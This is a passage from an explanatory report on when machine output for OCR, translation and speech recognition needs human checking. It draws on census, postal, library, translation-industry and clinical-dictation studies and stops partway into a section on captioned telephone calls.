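To measure the error rate, Lawson and colleagues proposed collecting a million images of handwritten mail from at least 120 sites and having people determine the correct answers for 100,000 of them. A random sample of 100,000 would measure a 1% error rate to within about 0.06 percentage points. The correct answers had to come from the same edition of the address database that the computer used, because addresses change.

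The Postal Service also offered a contractor incentives to reduce errors and to read more than 75% of handwritten mail, as part of an upgrade worth up to $153.8 million, according to Mayer. In 2005, USPS reported that its main machines for sorting large envelopes and magazines had raised their recognition rate by more than 2% while their error rate fell by 0.4%. These were different machines from the letter readers, but their higher recognition rate did not come from tolerating more errors.

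The last few per cent took much longer than people expected. When the Salt Lake City centre opened in 1994, the Postal Service expected it to run for ten years. It was still open after thirty, partly because it had taken on new kinds of hard cases, such as packages and change-of-address mail.

### Forms

Census and tax forms were harder for machines to read than addresses. In a 1994 test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), machines had to read handwritten descriptions of people's industry and occupation, averaging about 13 characters. Wilson and colleagues report that the machines got between 40% and 80% of the fields wrong. When the best machine rejected the half of its readings with the lowest confidence, its error rate fell to 6.3%.

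The people who keyed the 1990 census made errors in 8.5% of fields. The best machine could match that error rate only by rejecting more than 45% of the fields, which a person would still have to key. The main difficulty was separating the letters of a handwritten phrase. In NIST's earlier test on single characters, the best machine matched a human reader after rejecting less than 10% of them.

Wilson and colleagues also describe a comparison of two commercial products that shows why a buyer should look at the whole error-rejection curve. On clean images of handwritten digits, the newer product made a little over half as many errors as the older one when neither rejected any images, but only 12% as many when both rejected 15% of them. The newer product's advantage was much smaller on the full set of images, because misaligned forms had become the main source of error. Four people had also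 shifted their digits along by one box, writing 1 under the printed 0, for example, which better character recognition can't fix.

NIST's recipe for setting a confidence threshold was, in outline:

1. Get a prototype of the system, and have people key two small samples that represent the real forms.
2. Decide which differences from the correct answer count as errors.
3. Train the machine on the first sample.
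4. Run it on the second sample, sort its answers by confidence, and tabulate the error rate at each rejection rate.
5. Find a row of the table where both rates are acceptable, and use its confidence score as the threshold.
6. Compare the expected cost with that of keying everything.
7. If the machine is cheaper, accept its answers above the threshold, have people key the rest, and recalibrate from time to time.

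The second sample is necessary because a machine usually does better on the examples it learned from than on new ones. If the user sets the threshold using those examples, it is likely to be too low, and more errors than expected will get through on real forms.

Many systems failed because their users skipped a step or did it badly. Some went without a prototype to save money. Others used samples that didn't resemble the real work, or a poor rule for deciding what counted as an error. Sometimes no row of the table had acceptable rates, and the user had to improve the machine, relax the requirements or give up. Wilson and colleagues attribute the failure of a document system at the US tax authority partly to testing its components separately, which made the whole system look better than it was.

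They call a system that needs 100% human checking and correction "economically valueless". This is a judgement from experience, not a measurement, but it agrees with the earlier prediction that full checking won't pay when people can type the work almost as fast as they can check it.

Wilson and colleagues expected the Census Bureau to succeed, and in 2000 it largely did. Route Fifty's *Advanced OCR system will capture Census 2000* (1998) describes how the Bureau's software sorted readings into high and low confidence, and how data entry workers verified and corrected the uncertain ones. Data entry workers also saw most numbers outside an expected range, according to Social Explorer, a site that publishes census data. This second rule could catch some errors the machine made with high confidence.

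Conklin (2003), in *Evaluation of the Quality of the Data Capture System*, checked a sample of about 1.5 million forms. People keyed the whole sample again, and analysts compared both versions with what they thought each respondent had meant. The machine had accepted 78.9% of the 31.5 million written answers, with a typical error rate of about 1%. The answers it rejected, which people then keyed, had a typical error rate of about 5%. Conklin counted an answer as wrong only if it differed from the correct one by more than a set amount, so these figures aren't directly comparable with NIST's.

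The keyers may have made more errors because the machine passed them the answers that were hardest to read, not because they were careless. If the typical rates apply to all written answers, the overall error rate was about 1.9%, and more than half of the errors were in the fifth of answers that people keyed. Eliminating the machine's errors on the fields it accepted would therefore have left most of the mistakes in place.

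The Bureau had set an accuracy goal of 98% for the machine and 96.5% for its keyers, according to *2000 Census* (2000), a report by GAO, the auditor of the US Congress. By the Bureau's own measurements, the machine achieved about 99.3% and the keyers at least 97.6%. The higher goal for the machine makes sense if it can pass its hard cases to someone else and the keyers can't.

### Libraries

Libraries often used raw, unchecked OCR text, but only for search. Harvard used 42,272 pages of its old annual reports to test whether such text was good enough for this. Archivists and researchers typed a meaningful word or phrase from each of a random selection of pages, and the system searched for it in that page's raw text. *Measuring Search Retrieval Accuracy of Uncorrected OCR* (Chapman, 2001) reports that 96.6% of 1,986 searches succeeded. Having people type the pages would have cost about 10 to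 13 times as much per page as raw OCR.

Harvard also hoped to check pages selectively, using the software's confidence scores to pick out those that needed correction, but the scores didn't predict which searches would fail. Searches succeeded 96.64% of the time on pages with scores at or above the median and 96.50% of the time on the others. An earlier study at the University of Michigan had found that high scores from the same software did indicate high character accuracy. The results may differ partly because a search succeeds if the software reads the word correctly anywhere on the page.

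Publishers of accurate editions needed much better text. *How to Make Text Digital*, a guide for historians from the Center for History and New Media, roughly estimates that going from raw OCR to 99.995% accuracy multiplies the cost of digitisation by eight to ten. A skilled worker can correct only six to ten pages an hour, so a 300-page book would take 30 to 50 hours.

Correcting a small number of errors can therefore cost more than typing the document from scratch. Many publishers preferred to have two people type the same text independently. A computer then found where the two versions differed, and a third person resolved the differences. This check is cheap because nobody has to proofread the passages where the typists agree. An error gets through only if both typists make the same mistake or the third person chooses wrongly.

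JSTOR, an archive of academic journals, let readers search its raw text but showed them only an image of the original page, because it worried that visible errors would make its journals look careless. Users with visual impairments complained that hiding the text made it harder to use devices that read articles aloud.

### Changing the input to suit the machine

Some of the most successful users made the reading task easier instead of waiting for better machines. In the late 1950s, US banks adopted a standard for printing bank and account numbers along the bottom of cheques in magnetic ink. Each character's shape produces a distinct magnetic signal, so machines could read the numbers decades before they could read handwriting. But a bank can't print the amount in advance, so a clerk had to key it in, and a machine then added it in magnetic ink. The Alabama bank that turned $100,000 into $1,000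 made its mistake at this step.

The most useful change to forms was a separate box for each character, so the machine doesn't have to work out where one letter ends and the next begins. Printing forms in ink that disappears when scanned also helps. In 1996 Wilson and colleagues knew of no successful commercial system that read handwritten words or phrases from a single box. Many organisations gave up on OCR when they learned they would have to redesign their forms, usually because they assumed people wouldn't fill in the new ones properly. Wilson and colleagues suggested testing this assumption on a small group first.

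Barcodes let the Postal Service avoid reading the same address twice. Once a computer or a keyer had worked out an address, a machine sprayed it on the envelope as a barcode, and later sorting machines read only that. Many mailers printed the barcode themselves, so the Postal Service didn't have to read the addresses on their letters. The 2000 census forms came back in envelopes with barcodes that identified each household's address, so the Census Bureau didn't have to read it.

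The most drastic change is to remove the handwriting altogether. Conklin thought machines would probably keep a supporting role in the census as long as its long form asked for huge numbers of written answers. The 2010 census had no long form, because a separate survey had taken over its questions.

These changes raise accuracy and coverage without improving the recognition software, so a forecast based only on the software would miss them. They also move work to other people. Someone who prints one letter per box is doing work the software would otherwise have to do, and an organisation can require this only if it controls the form.

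### AI models as document readers

By 2025 and 2026, general-purpose AI models could read whole pages, including tables and handwriting, without boxes or special ink. But they still misread digits, and the result can look plausible, like the wrong sum in the *FinCriticalED* example.

The cheque reader identified doubtful cases by comparing rival readings of the same ink. A language model instead writes its answer piece by piece and gives each piece a probability that depends on the text so far as well as on the image, so it may give a wrong number a high probability if that number fits the context. Users can also ask the model how confident it is, but its stated confidence may not match its error rate.

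The evidence so far is mixed. When the scans were very blurry, the agents in *TreasuryQA Bench* often gave answers based on misread digits. A well-calibrated reader would have passed many of those questions to a person. In Ahuja's tests, confidence scores saved reviewers a lot of work on mostly synthetic documents but barely helped on summaries of real filings.

AI models therefore give some indication of when their readings may be wrong, but it is not reliable enough for a user to set a confidence threshold on one kind of document and use it on another. A bank that wanted to accept a model's confident readings without checking them would have to follow NIST's procedure on its own documents, and repeat it whenever the supplier changed the model.

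## Machine translation: drafts for editing and raw text for reading

Cheque readers could pass doubtful amounts to a clerk, but most translation systems could not reliably identify their own doubtful sentences. Users therefore either had a translator correct all the output (*post-editing*) or read it uncorrected. In the 1960s a US committee worked out the cost of both approaches and recommended neither.

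### The ALPAC report

US defence, intelligence and science agencies had funded machine translation research for about a decade when they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy's Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) responded with *Language and Machines* (1966). The committee asked whether machines could cut the cost of translation, improve it, or meet some operational need.

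The National Academies' *Cost Estimates of Various Types of Translation* compared costs for a hypothetical agency whose 50 analysts read 11 million words of Russian a year.

| Method | Yearly cost | Quality, in the committee's view |
|---|---|---|
| Translators on the staff | $440,000 | Good |
| Contract translators | $350,000 | Fair to good |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $240,000 | Fair |
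| Post-edited machine translation | $400,000 | Fair |
| Raw machine translation | $80,000 or more | Unsatisfactory |

The Joint Publications Research Service was a government office that sent texts to part-time specialists, who translated them at home. It charged much less than the cost of post-editing machine output, even though the post-editing figure left out overheads. Machine translation with post-editing also needed 22 people, including 14 post-editors who had to know Russian. The committee thought the agency might as well hire a few more translators.

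Post-editing could still have been worthwhile if it had been much faster than translating. To find out, the committee asked translators to translate one passage from a Russian book on cybernetics and correct a machine translation of another. The National Academies' *Translation Versus Postediting of Machine Translation* reports that the 23 people who replied averaged 8.7 words a minute at both tasks. Eight of them said they almost had to translate the original to correct the machine's version.

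The four fastest translators slowed from 16.3 words a minute to 10.4 when they post-edited, while the four slowest sped up from 5.3 to 8.5. The committee concluded that post-editing wastes the skills of good translators and helps slow ones. Some of this pattern may be an accident of measurement, because a translator who happened to find the first passage easy would count as fast and would probably look slower on the second whatever the task. But the average still shows that full checking couldn't save money here, however little the machine cost.

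For raw output, the committee calculated the saving per 1,000 words as

$$S = C_H - C_M - W N (T_M - T_H)$$

Here *C*<sub>H</sub> is the cost of human translation ($21.60), *C*<sub>M</sub> the cost of machine translation ($7.63), *W* the hourly cost of a reader's time ($10) and *N* the number of readers. *T*<sub>M</sub> and *T*<sub>H</sub> are the hours it takes to read each version. Tests had suggested that people took twice as long to read raw output, 0.16 hours instead of 0.08, so each reader lost 80 cents' worth of time. Machine translation saved $13.17 with one reader, but with 18 or more it cost more overall than human translation. One agency routinely made 175 copies of most of its translations.

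Some of those copies may not have been read, though. If only one recipient in ten had read the documents, each document would have had 17.5 readers, almost exactly the break-even point. The committee suspected that agencies were translating material nobody wanted. The formula also understates the cost of machine translation, because it counts slow reading but not misunderstanding. The committee found raw output "sometimes misleading and sometimes wrong", and an analyst who acted on a wrong sentence could have lost far more than 80 cents.

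The committee preferred a more limited use of computers. At a West German military translation agency, translators underlined the technical terms they didn't know, and a computer printed a glossary for that text. The translators still wrote every sentence, so nobody had to check a machine's draft. The National Academies' *Machine-Aided Translation at Mannheim and Luxembourg* describes a small experiment in which translators without a glossary took 66% longer on average, and those with one made a third fewer errors.

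*ALPAC* (Hutchins 1996) accepts that the committee was right about the quality of machine translation at the time. The committee's figures support that judgement for the use it considered, translating Russian documents for US government readers, who had plenty of cheap translators available. About 500 translators were looking for work through the Washington employment office, which had no requests for a full-time translator. Hutchins faults the committee for ignoring commerce and industry, where companies needed many more languages. The committee also said little about readers who wanted a rough version quickly. Even so, its report ended most US government funding for machine translation for about twenty years.

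The committee did recognise that quality should depend on use. In the National Academies' *The Crucial Problems of Translation*, it called a polished translation for a few readers a waste of time and money, and a poor translation of something meant for an archive even more wasteful. Machine translation later spread largely by matching quality to use, among people whose needs differed from those of the committee's analysts.

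### Weather forecasts and other narrow languages

Canada publishes its weather forecasts in English and French. Translating them was so repetitive that translators tended not to stay long. A group at the University of Montreal built METEO, a system to translate the forecasts, which went into daily use in 1977.

According to Jonathan Slocum's *A Survey of Machine Translation* (1985), METEO took English forecasts from the weather service's communications network, translated them and sent the French versions back without human review. It passed any text it couldn't analyse to a human translator. Slocum reports that METEO translated 90–95% of its input correctly and left the remaining 5–10% to people.

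This was selective checking, which banks later used for cheques, but METEO needed no confidence score. Weather forecasts use a small vocabulary and a few sentence patterns, so a sentence that fitted METEO's grammar was unlikely to have a second meaning. A sentence that didn't fit often contained a typing error or an unfamiliar word, and the system could detect that none of its rules covered it.

The same group then developed TAUM-AVIATION to translate aircraft maintenance manuals. The sentences were longer and more varied, and an error in a manual could endanger an aircraft, so translators had to revise the output. The sponsors ended the project in 1981 after an evaluation found it too expensive. Its developers were as skilled as METEO's, so the most likely reasons for the different outcome are the wider range of language and the need for revision.

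Some companies restricted the language of their own documents. From the late 1970s, Xerox had its technical writers use a limited form of English, which made its manuals easier for the commercial system Systran to translate. As with the separate boxes on forms, this was practical only because the company controlled the input.

### Readers who want the gist

Other users read the translations unedited and put up with the errors. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US nuclear research centre, had a system for translating Russian papers. In the mid-1960s, between 16 and 20 of its scientists regularly read the raw output, though none was enthusiastic about the grammar. François Kertesz, who helped run the laboratory's information division, said that machine translation cost no less than human translation but arrived much sooner.

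Unlike the analysts in the committee's calculation, these readers knew the subject, so they could often tell when a sentence made no sense. They could also order a human translation if a paper turned out to be important. If a rough translation helps a scientist discard nine papers out of ten, most of its benefit comes before anyone relies on a detail. The main danger is that the machine makes a relevant paper look irrelevant, because the reader then has no reason to order a better translation.

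The European Commission bought rights to Systran in 1976 and came to use machine translation in two ways. Officials could read raw output to find out what a document was about, and translators corrected drafts of texts meant for publication. Eurozine's *lost in machine translation* reports that the Commission has recently spent much more on translation technology and recruited fewer people, and that post-editing has become a crucial part of its translators' work.

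Free online services brought raw machine translation to the general public. Google said in 2016 that its service was translating more than 100 billion words a day. Human translators could not have checked that much text, and most of it would otherwise have gone untranslated. In that case, a machine can be far less accurate than a translator and still be worth using, as long as the reader doesn't rely on it for something that matters.

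### How much time post-editing saves

Better systems made post-editing worthwhile in some kinds of work. Mirko Plitt and François Masselot tested a statistical system at the software company Autodesk for their 2010 paper, *A Productivity Test of Statistical Machine Translation Post-Editing in a Typical Localisation Context*. Twelve translators worked from English into French, Italian, German or Spanish, sometimes with a machine draft and sometimes without. The drafts raised their output by 74% on average, cutting the time for a given text by 43%. Individual gains in output ranged from 20% to 131%. Autodesk's reviewers also found fewer errors in the post-edited text.

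Software documentation suits this method because it is repetitive and the company had many past translations to train the system on. The gain may be much smaller elsewhere. In *Post-Editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Samuel Läubli and colleagues tested neural translation at a Swiss bank with translators who already had a database of past translations. Adding machine drafts raised their speed by about 60% from German into French but only 9% from German into Italian.

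An earlier experiment by Marina Sanchez-Torron and Philipp Koehn measured how much faster post-editors work when the translation system is better. They used nine statistical systems, which they had deliberately made worse to different degrees, and measured quality with BLEU, an automatic score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. For each additional BLEU point, post-editors spent 0.16 seconds less per word, or 3–4% less time.

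The relationship didn't hold for good neural systems. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021), a study by Charles University and the translation software company Memsource, tested 13 of them on 99 short passages translated from English to Czech. The passages came from news stories, a lease, an audit report and technical documentation. Fifteen professionals edited the drafts, and 17 others reviewed the results. For comparison, some texts came with no draft, and others with a finished human translation that the editors couldn't distinguish from machine output.

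The table shows seconds per word for the two people together.

| Starting text | BLEU | Editing or translating | Review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished human translation | n/a | 3.17 | 2.32 | 5.49 |
| Fastest system to edit | 36.4 | 4.10 | 2.12 | 6.22 |
| System with the lowest BLEU | 25.4 | 5.13 | 2.29 | 7.42 |
| Average of the 13 systems | 34.7 | 5.83 | 3.33 | 9.16 |
| No draft | n/a | 6.00 | 3.37 | 9.37 |
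| System that used whole-document context | 37.4 | 8.01 | 2.34 | 10.35 |

On average, the machine drafts saved only about 3% of the first person's time and 2% of the total. For six of the 13 systems, editing took longer than translating from scratch. Drafts from the system with the lowest BLEU score were faster to edit than those from several systems with much higher scores. Zouhar and colleagues conclude that translation companies shouldn't expect small improvements in automatic scores to save much time.

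Better drafts may still save time despite this result. Each system's output was divided among eight editors, and editors differ a lot in speed, so a system could look slow because it happened to get slow editors. The timing software also counted interruptions, and the correction for these affected the results. The finished human translations took about half as long to edit as the average machine draft, which suggests a large enough improvement in quality does save time.

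The study found a clearer benefit in quality. Reviewers graded the errors in each sentence from 0 (neutral) to 3 (critical) and added up the grades. Human translations made without a draft averaged 0.61. Drafts from the whole-document system averaged 0.83 unedited, but only 0.28 after an editor had corrected them. That editing took a third longer than translating from scratch. A publisher might accept the extra time for safety instructions but probably not for hotel reviews.

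Reviewers who received the raw drafts made surprisingly few changes to them. Aleš Tamchyna, one of the researchers, suggested in the trade publication Slator's *Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research* that the reviewers had probably expected the text to be correct already. He also asked whether companies could skip the editing stage altogether. Reviewing the raw drafts took about 4 seconds per word, less than half the time of the two-stage process. But nobody measured how many errors remained after that single review, and fluent text can make errors easy to miss, so the faster process could leave more errors in the final text.

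Post-editing therefore saves time less reliably than the earlier calculation about checking implied. It was much faster than translating from scratch at Autodesk but mostly wasn't in the Memsource study, because a careful editor still had to read the source, judge the draft and often rewrite it.

### Hospital discharge instructions

US emergency departments send patients home with written instructions about medicines, warning signs and follow-up appointments. Many patients don't read English, and few hospitals can get the instructions translated into every language before the patient goes home. A translation engine can do it in seconds, but the patient can't compare the translation with the original, and the doctor usually can't read the translation.

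Elaine Khoong and colleagues (2019) tested Google Translate on 100 sets of real discharge instructions, containing 647 sentences, in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*. It translated 92% of the sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. About 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones contained errors that could have caused significant harm.

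Patients take home whole sheets, which averaged about 6.5 sentences. If harmful errors occurred independently across sentences, about 12% of the Spanish sheets and 42% of the Chinese ones would contain at least one. The true shares are probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in badly written or technical instructions.

Breena Taira and colleagues (2021) covered more languages in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*. They translated 20 common instructions and asked native speakers whether the translations kept the original meaning. The speakers said they did in 82.5% of 400 assessments, with large differences between languages.

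| Language | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|
| Spanish | 94% |
| Tagalog | 90% |
| Korean | 82.5% |
| Chinese | 81.7% |
| Farsi | 67.5% |
| Armenian | 55% |

In one Armenian translation, advice to take ibuprofen for pain became advice to take an anti-tank missile. A patient would notice that mistake. In a Chinese translation, an instruction to stop taking the blood thinner Coumadin became an instruction to stop taking soybeans. The second error is more dangerous because a patient might believe it and keep taking the drug.

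Both studies tested older engines, and current AI models would probably do better, especially in Spanish. But the differences between languages still make it risky for a hospital to set one policy for all its patients. A hospital could test a system in Spanish, find it acceptable, and then use it in Armenian, where the system had far less training text and the hospital may have nobody who can spot the errors.

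US regulators responded with a rule about checking. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued regulations under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. If such a programme uses machine translation, a qualified human translator must review the result in any of three situations:

- The text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
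- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Discharge instructions will usually meet at least one of these conditions. The rule sets no error rate below which a hospital may skip the review, so the requirement still applies when the translation engine improves. The rule also sorts texts by their stakes and difficulty, whereas a cheque reader sorts items by its confidence score. A person must therefore review a translated dosage even if the engine gives it a high confidence score.

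The requirement took effect in July 2024. In March 2025 President Trump made English the official language of the United States and revoked an older order on language assistance, but an executive order doesn't by itself repeal a regulation. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 regulations on gender identity but left the translation requirement in place.

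The rule makes translations safer only if hospitals can find reviewers in time. If a patient who speaks a less common language leaves at three in the morning and no translator is available, staff might use a telephone interpreter, hand over English instructions, or break the rule. Even an unreliable translation might help a patient more than English instructions they can't read, but it might also mislead someone who would otherwise have asked for an explanation.

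### Who checks translations now, and what they earn

Machine output has become a normal starting point for professional translation. In *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees’ translation and post-editing competence development I*, Lesznyák (2026) cites the yearly European Language Industry Survey, in which the reported use of machine translation in professional translation businesses grew from just over 30% in 2023 to 40% in 2024 and more than 50% in 2025. These figures were below common estimates, and translators interviewed at the expensive end of the market also reported less machine translation than researchers had expected.

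*Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) surveyed members of the province's professional association of translators at the end of 2025. More respondents agreed than disagreed that their work had shifted from translating towards post-editing, and many said they had lost work. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29.4% were considering it. Only 175 of about 2,750 members completed the survey, and the translators who had suffered most may have been more likely to respond, or may already have left.

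Translation companies still appear to check most of this output. In RWS's *Five ways AI reshaped the translation industry in 2025*, between 90% and 98% of respondents who used machine translation or language models did some post-editing. RWS sells translation services, and the figure doesn't measure how much of the text these users edit.

The newspaper report *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026) quotes estimates from Peng Tianyang, who heads the translation school at Beijing International Studies University. Chinese firms reportedly deliver nearly 30% of translation jobs by technology alone and about 40% as post-edited machine output. If the figures are right, customers now pay for some unchecked machine translation, so its use is no longer confined to people reading for themselves. Peng added that no reputable publisher would print an unedited machine translation.

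People still insist on human translators where an error could lead to someone losing their rights or their life. The Finnish article *Mihin kääntäjiä ja tulkkeja enää tarvitaan tekoälyn aikakaudella?* collected 14 responses from bodies including the police's language services, the register of legal interpreters and the Commission's translation department. The respondents considered human translators and interpreters indispensable. Many of them work in or speak for the profession, so this is weak evidence about what courts or hospitals will do when money is short.

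Companies are also trying to check fewer translations by hand. Machine Translate's newsletter reported in May 2026 that manual checking had become the bottleneck for high-value content, and that large companies were using AI to approve millions of segments. Research in the proceedings of the *Conference of the European Association for Machine Translation* (2026) combines the judgements of several language models to decide whether a translation is free of major and critical errors, and so fit to publish without editing. Such methods would allow general translation systems to send only the doubtful cases to people, as METEO did in its narrow field. They depend on the models detecting errors that a fluent translation hides.

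Pay has fallen for much of the translation work that people still do. FT中文网's *How AI has de-skilled translation* describes agencies that stopped paying for subtitles translated from scratch. They now send freelancers a machine draft, expect them to finish much faster, and have cut their rates accordingly. Language Log's *Machine translators vs. human translators* describes publishers and universities that expect post-editing for a fraction of the normal price. According to Ara Balears's *Now I do believe that machines can affect my profession*, surveys have found that more than a third of translators have lost commissions or income.

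There were already signs of this in the 1966 experiment. Eleven of the 20 translators who answered said they would regularly post-edit for less than their usual rate, and more than half of those would have accepted half pay or less. Yet only one of them had post-edited fast enough to keep the same hourly income at the lower rate.

Lower rates can also weaken the check. If a client pays half the normal rate per word for post-editing, a translator working at the average speeds in the Memsource study would earn about half as much per hour as before. To earn the same, they would have to spend only 3 seconds on each word, slightly less than the editors in that study spent on finished human translations.

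## Speech recognition: small vocabularies, dictation and clinical notes

Telephone companies could use speech recognition long before machines could follow an ordinary conversation, because they could choose what to ask their callers. Translation companies don't have that control, since they have to work with whatever text their clients send.

### Operator calls

In 1969 John Pierce, who had chaired ALPAC, argued in an article that speech recognition was futile because machines lacked the necessary knowledge of language and everyday life. In *Applications of Voice-Processing Technology in Telecommunications*, Wilpon (1994) agreed that machines still couldn't transcribe natural speech as well as a stenographer. But Pierce hadn't foreseen that a recogniser with a tiny vocabulary would be useful.

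Wilpon worked at AT&T, which in 1985 began studying whether a machine could take over calls where the operator mainly had to find out who would pay. AT&T's system had a vocabulary of five terms: the four billing types (collect, calling card, person-to-person and third number) and "operator". A caller dialled 0 and a long-distance number, and a recorded voice asked which type of call it was. For a collect call, the machine recorded the caller's name, rang the other person, played the name and asked for a yes or no.

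In the early trials, about 20% of replies contained something besides the command, such as background noise or a full sentence like "I want to make a collect call please". AT&T then developed *wordspotting*, which picks out a key word from the surrounding speech or noise. In later field trials, the machine completed about 95% of the calls that were candidates for automation.

That 95% is the system's coverage, not its accuracy. The Christian Science Monitor's *AT&T Operators Try to Pull Plug On Technology* reports that a caller could say "operator" at any point to reach a person, and that a noise or phrase the machine couldn't interpret also sent the call to a person. This was selective checking, and the caller could also check the result because the machine announced the type of call before putting it through.

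Some errors would still get past both checks. A consultant quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Will Cut Up to a Third of Its Operators* (1992) pointed out that the machine might mistake "I don't know" for "no" and hang up. The caller would then have to dial again, which is annoying but does little harm. Four in five users in the Dallas test rated the system good or excellent.

AT&T began installing the service nationally in 1992, and Wilpon estimated that it would be handling more than a billion calls a year by the end of 1993. AT&T expected to eliminate between 3,000 and 6,000 of its 18,000 operator jobs by the end of 1994, and planned to close 21 of its 31 operator offices. The remaining operators would take the calls the machine couldn't handle. The union objected that operators sometimes saved lives, for example by giving first-aid instructions to the parents of choking babies. AT&T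 replied that people in an emergency were much more likely to dial 911 or a local operator.

Wilpon thought users would be less forgiving of a machine that replaced an attendant to save the company money than of one that offered them something new. In Japan, over 80% of telephones had rotary dials in 1981, so most callers couldn't press buttons to get their bank balance. A service called Anser let them speak instead, and recognised its 16-word vocabulary with 96.5% accuracy. By the early 1990s it handled more than 360 million calls a year for over 600 banks, though only about a quarter of its customers chose to use speech.

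Long numbers were harder, for the same reason that long fields on forms are. The telephone company NYNEX asked callers to say the number they had dialled. Yashchin and Ortel (1991) reported in *Experience with speech recognition in automating telephone operator functions* that, on 881 replies containing only digits, the company's recogniser got 85% of the digits right but only 49% of the whole numbers.

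In *Applications of Speech Recognition in the Area of Telecommunications*, a 1997 paper from AT&T, Rabiner wrote that building a service to recognize spoken credit card numbers was "a formula for failure" until the error rate fell below 0.5% per digit. At that rate, he put the error rate for a 16-digit number at 10% or more, though it would be 7.7% if errors were independent. He was concerned about frustrating customers, not about charging the wrong card. Card numbers contain a check digit that exposes any single wrong digit, so most errors would be easy to catch, but the threshold was still strict because customers would have to repeat the number.

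### Medical dictation

Doctors can't limit themselves to five terms, so transcripts of their speech need more correction. Hospitals have organised this correction in two ways. In *back-end* dictation, software turns the doctor's recording into a draft, a professional transcriptionist corrects it, and the doctor reviews and signs the result. In *front-end* dictation, the words appear on the doctor's screen and the doctor corrects them without a transcriptionist.

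Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, measured the errors in notes after each stage of back-end dictation. They studied 217 notes that 144 doctors at two US health organisations dictated in 2016. A trainee pharmacist or medical student replayed each recording at different speeds to produce a correct transcript. Two annotators then marked the errors in the machine's draft, the transcriptionist's version and the signed note. Two practising doctors judged which errors were clinically significant, meaning they could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care, including indirectly through billing or litigation.

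| | Machine's draft | After the transcriptionist | After the doctor signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 words | 7.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Notes with any error (of 217) | 209 | 129 | 92 |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Share of errors that were clinically significant | 5.7% | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| Notes with a clinically significant error (of 217) | 138 | 32 | 17 |

In one draft the drug Rapamune became verapamil, and in another a patient who "disagreed" with a recommendation "did agree" with it. The transcriptionists removed about 94% of all errors and 91% of the clinically significant ones. The doctors then removed about half of the remaining significant errors. The true error counts are probably a little higher at every stage, because each annotator missed about a fifth of the errors the other found.

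The doctors' review was often superficial. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left a conspicuous blank for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes still contained these blanks, and in three the missing word was clinically significant. Doctors took about a day or more to sign half of the notes, and one was signed after 146 days, when the doctor could hardly have remembered dictating it.

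Based on these figures, removing the transcriptionist may be risky. If doctors caught only half of the significant errors in the machine's raw drafts, the average signed note would contain about one such error. They might do better, since raw drafts contain more obvious mistakes and a doctor who knows nobody else has checked the text may read it more carefully. But Zhou and colleagues also cite a study of Australian emergency departments in which doctors using front-end dictation took 18% longer than with a keyboard and mouse and produced 4.3 times as many errors.

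A hospital can still save money this way, because it stops paying the transcriptionist. Suppose a draft takes ten minutes to correct, whoever does it. A transcriptionist on $24 an hour costs the hospital $4. A doctor's time at $120 an hour is worth $20, so *v*, the cost of checking in the earlier arithmetic, rises fivefold. But if the doctor is on a fixed salary and makes the corrections in the evening, the hospital's wage bill falls by $4 per note. The hospital therefore has an incentive to adopt front-end dictation, even though nobody saves any time and the work costs more in total. A forecaster who looked only at total time or accuracy would expect hospitals to reject it.

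### What "human parity" measured

The draft notes in that study date from 2016, the year Microsoft researchers announced that their system had matched professional transcribers on conversational speech. The two results are compatible because the researchers claimed parity only for a specific kind of recording.

Microsoft used a standard test made of two sets of telephone calls. Switchboard contains calls between strangers, and CallHome contains calls between friends and relatives. To find the human error rate, the researchers sent the recordings through the company's usual transcription service, in which one person transcribes and a second listens and corrects. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) reports that the transcribers had a word error rate of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. The machine's error rates were 5.8% and 11%, according to *Automatic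 Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025).

The human error rate depends heavily on how carefully people work. On a related test, very careful transcribers differed from one another on 4.1–4.5% of words, and quick ones on 9.6%. Microsoft wanted the rate for professionals on an ordinary working day, which is a sensible benchmark for a company that would otherwise hire them but isn't the best that people can do. The transcribers also heard the same short fragments as the machine, so they couldn't use the rest of the conversation to work out an unclear word. Human transcribers also produced the "correct" transcripts, so some of the errors counted against both people and the machine may have been mistakes in those transcripts.

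IBM researchers were surprised by Microsoft's human error rates and ran their own transcription test. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), they concluded that parity with humans was close but not yet achieved on Switchboard, and "a distant dream" on CallHome. They noted that nearly all available training data resembled Switchboard. Machines lost much more accuracy than expert transcribers when the speakers were relatives rather than strangers.

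If a switch from strangers to relatives had that effect, there was little reason to expect parity to hold in a noisy clinic, with an accent that was rare in the training data, or with the names of drugs. Even parity might not have been enough. At an error rate of 5.9%, the average clinical note in the study by Zhou and colleagues (507 words) would contain about 30 errors. The transcriptionists in that study left about two per note. Their task was easier, because they were correcting one person's dictation instead of transcribing a conversation, but a hospital would have compared the machine's accuracy with theirs.

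### Captioned telephone calls

A captioned telephone shows a person with hearing loss the other party's words as text. In the United States, a public fund pays companies to provide the service under Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules. Human assistants used to help produce all the captions. Fully automatic captions are a case of unchecked use.

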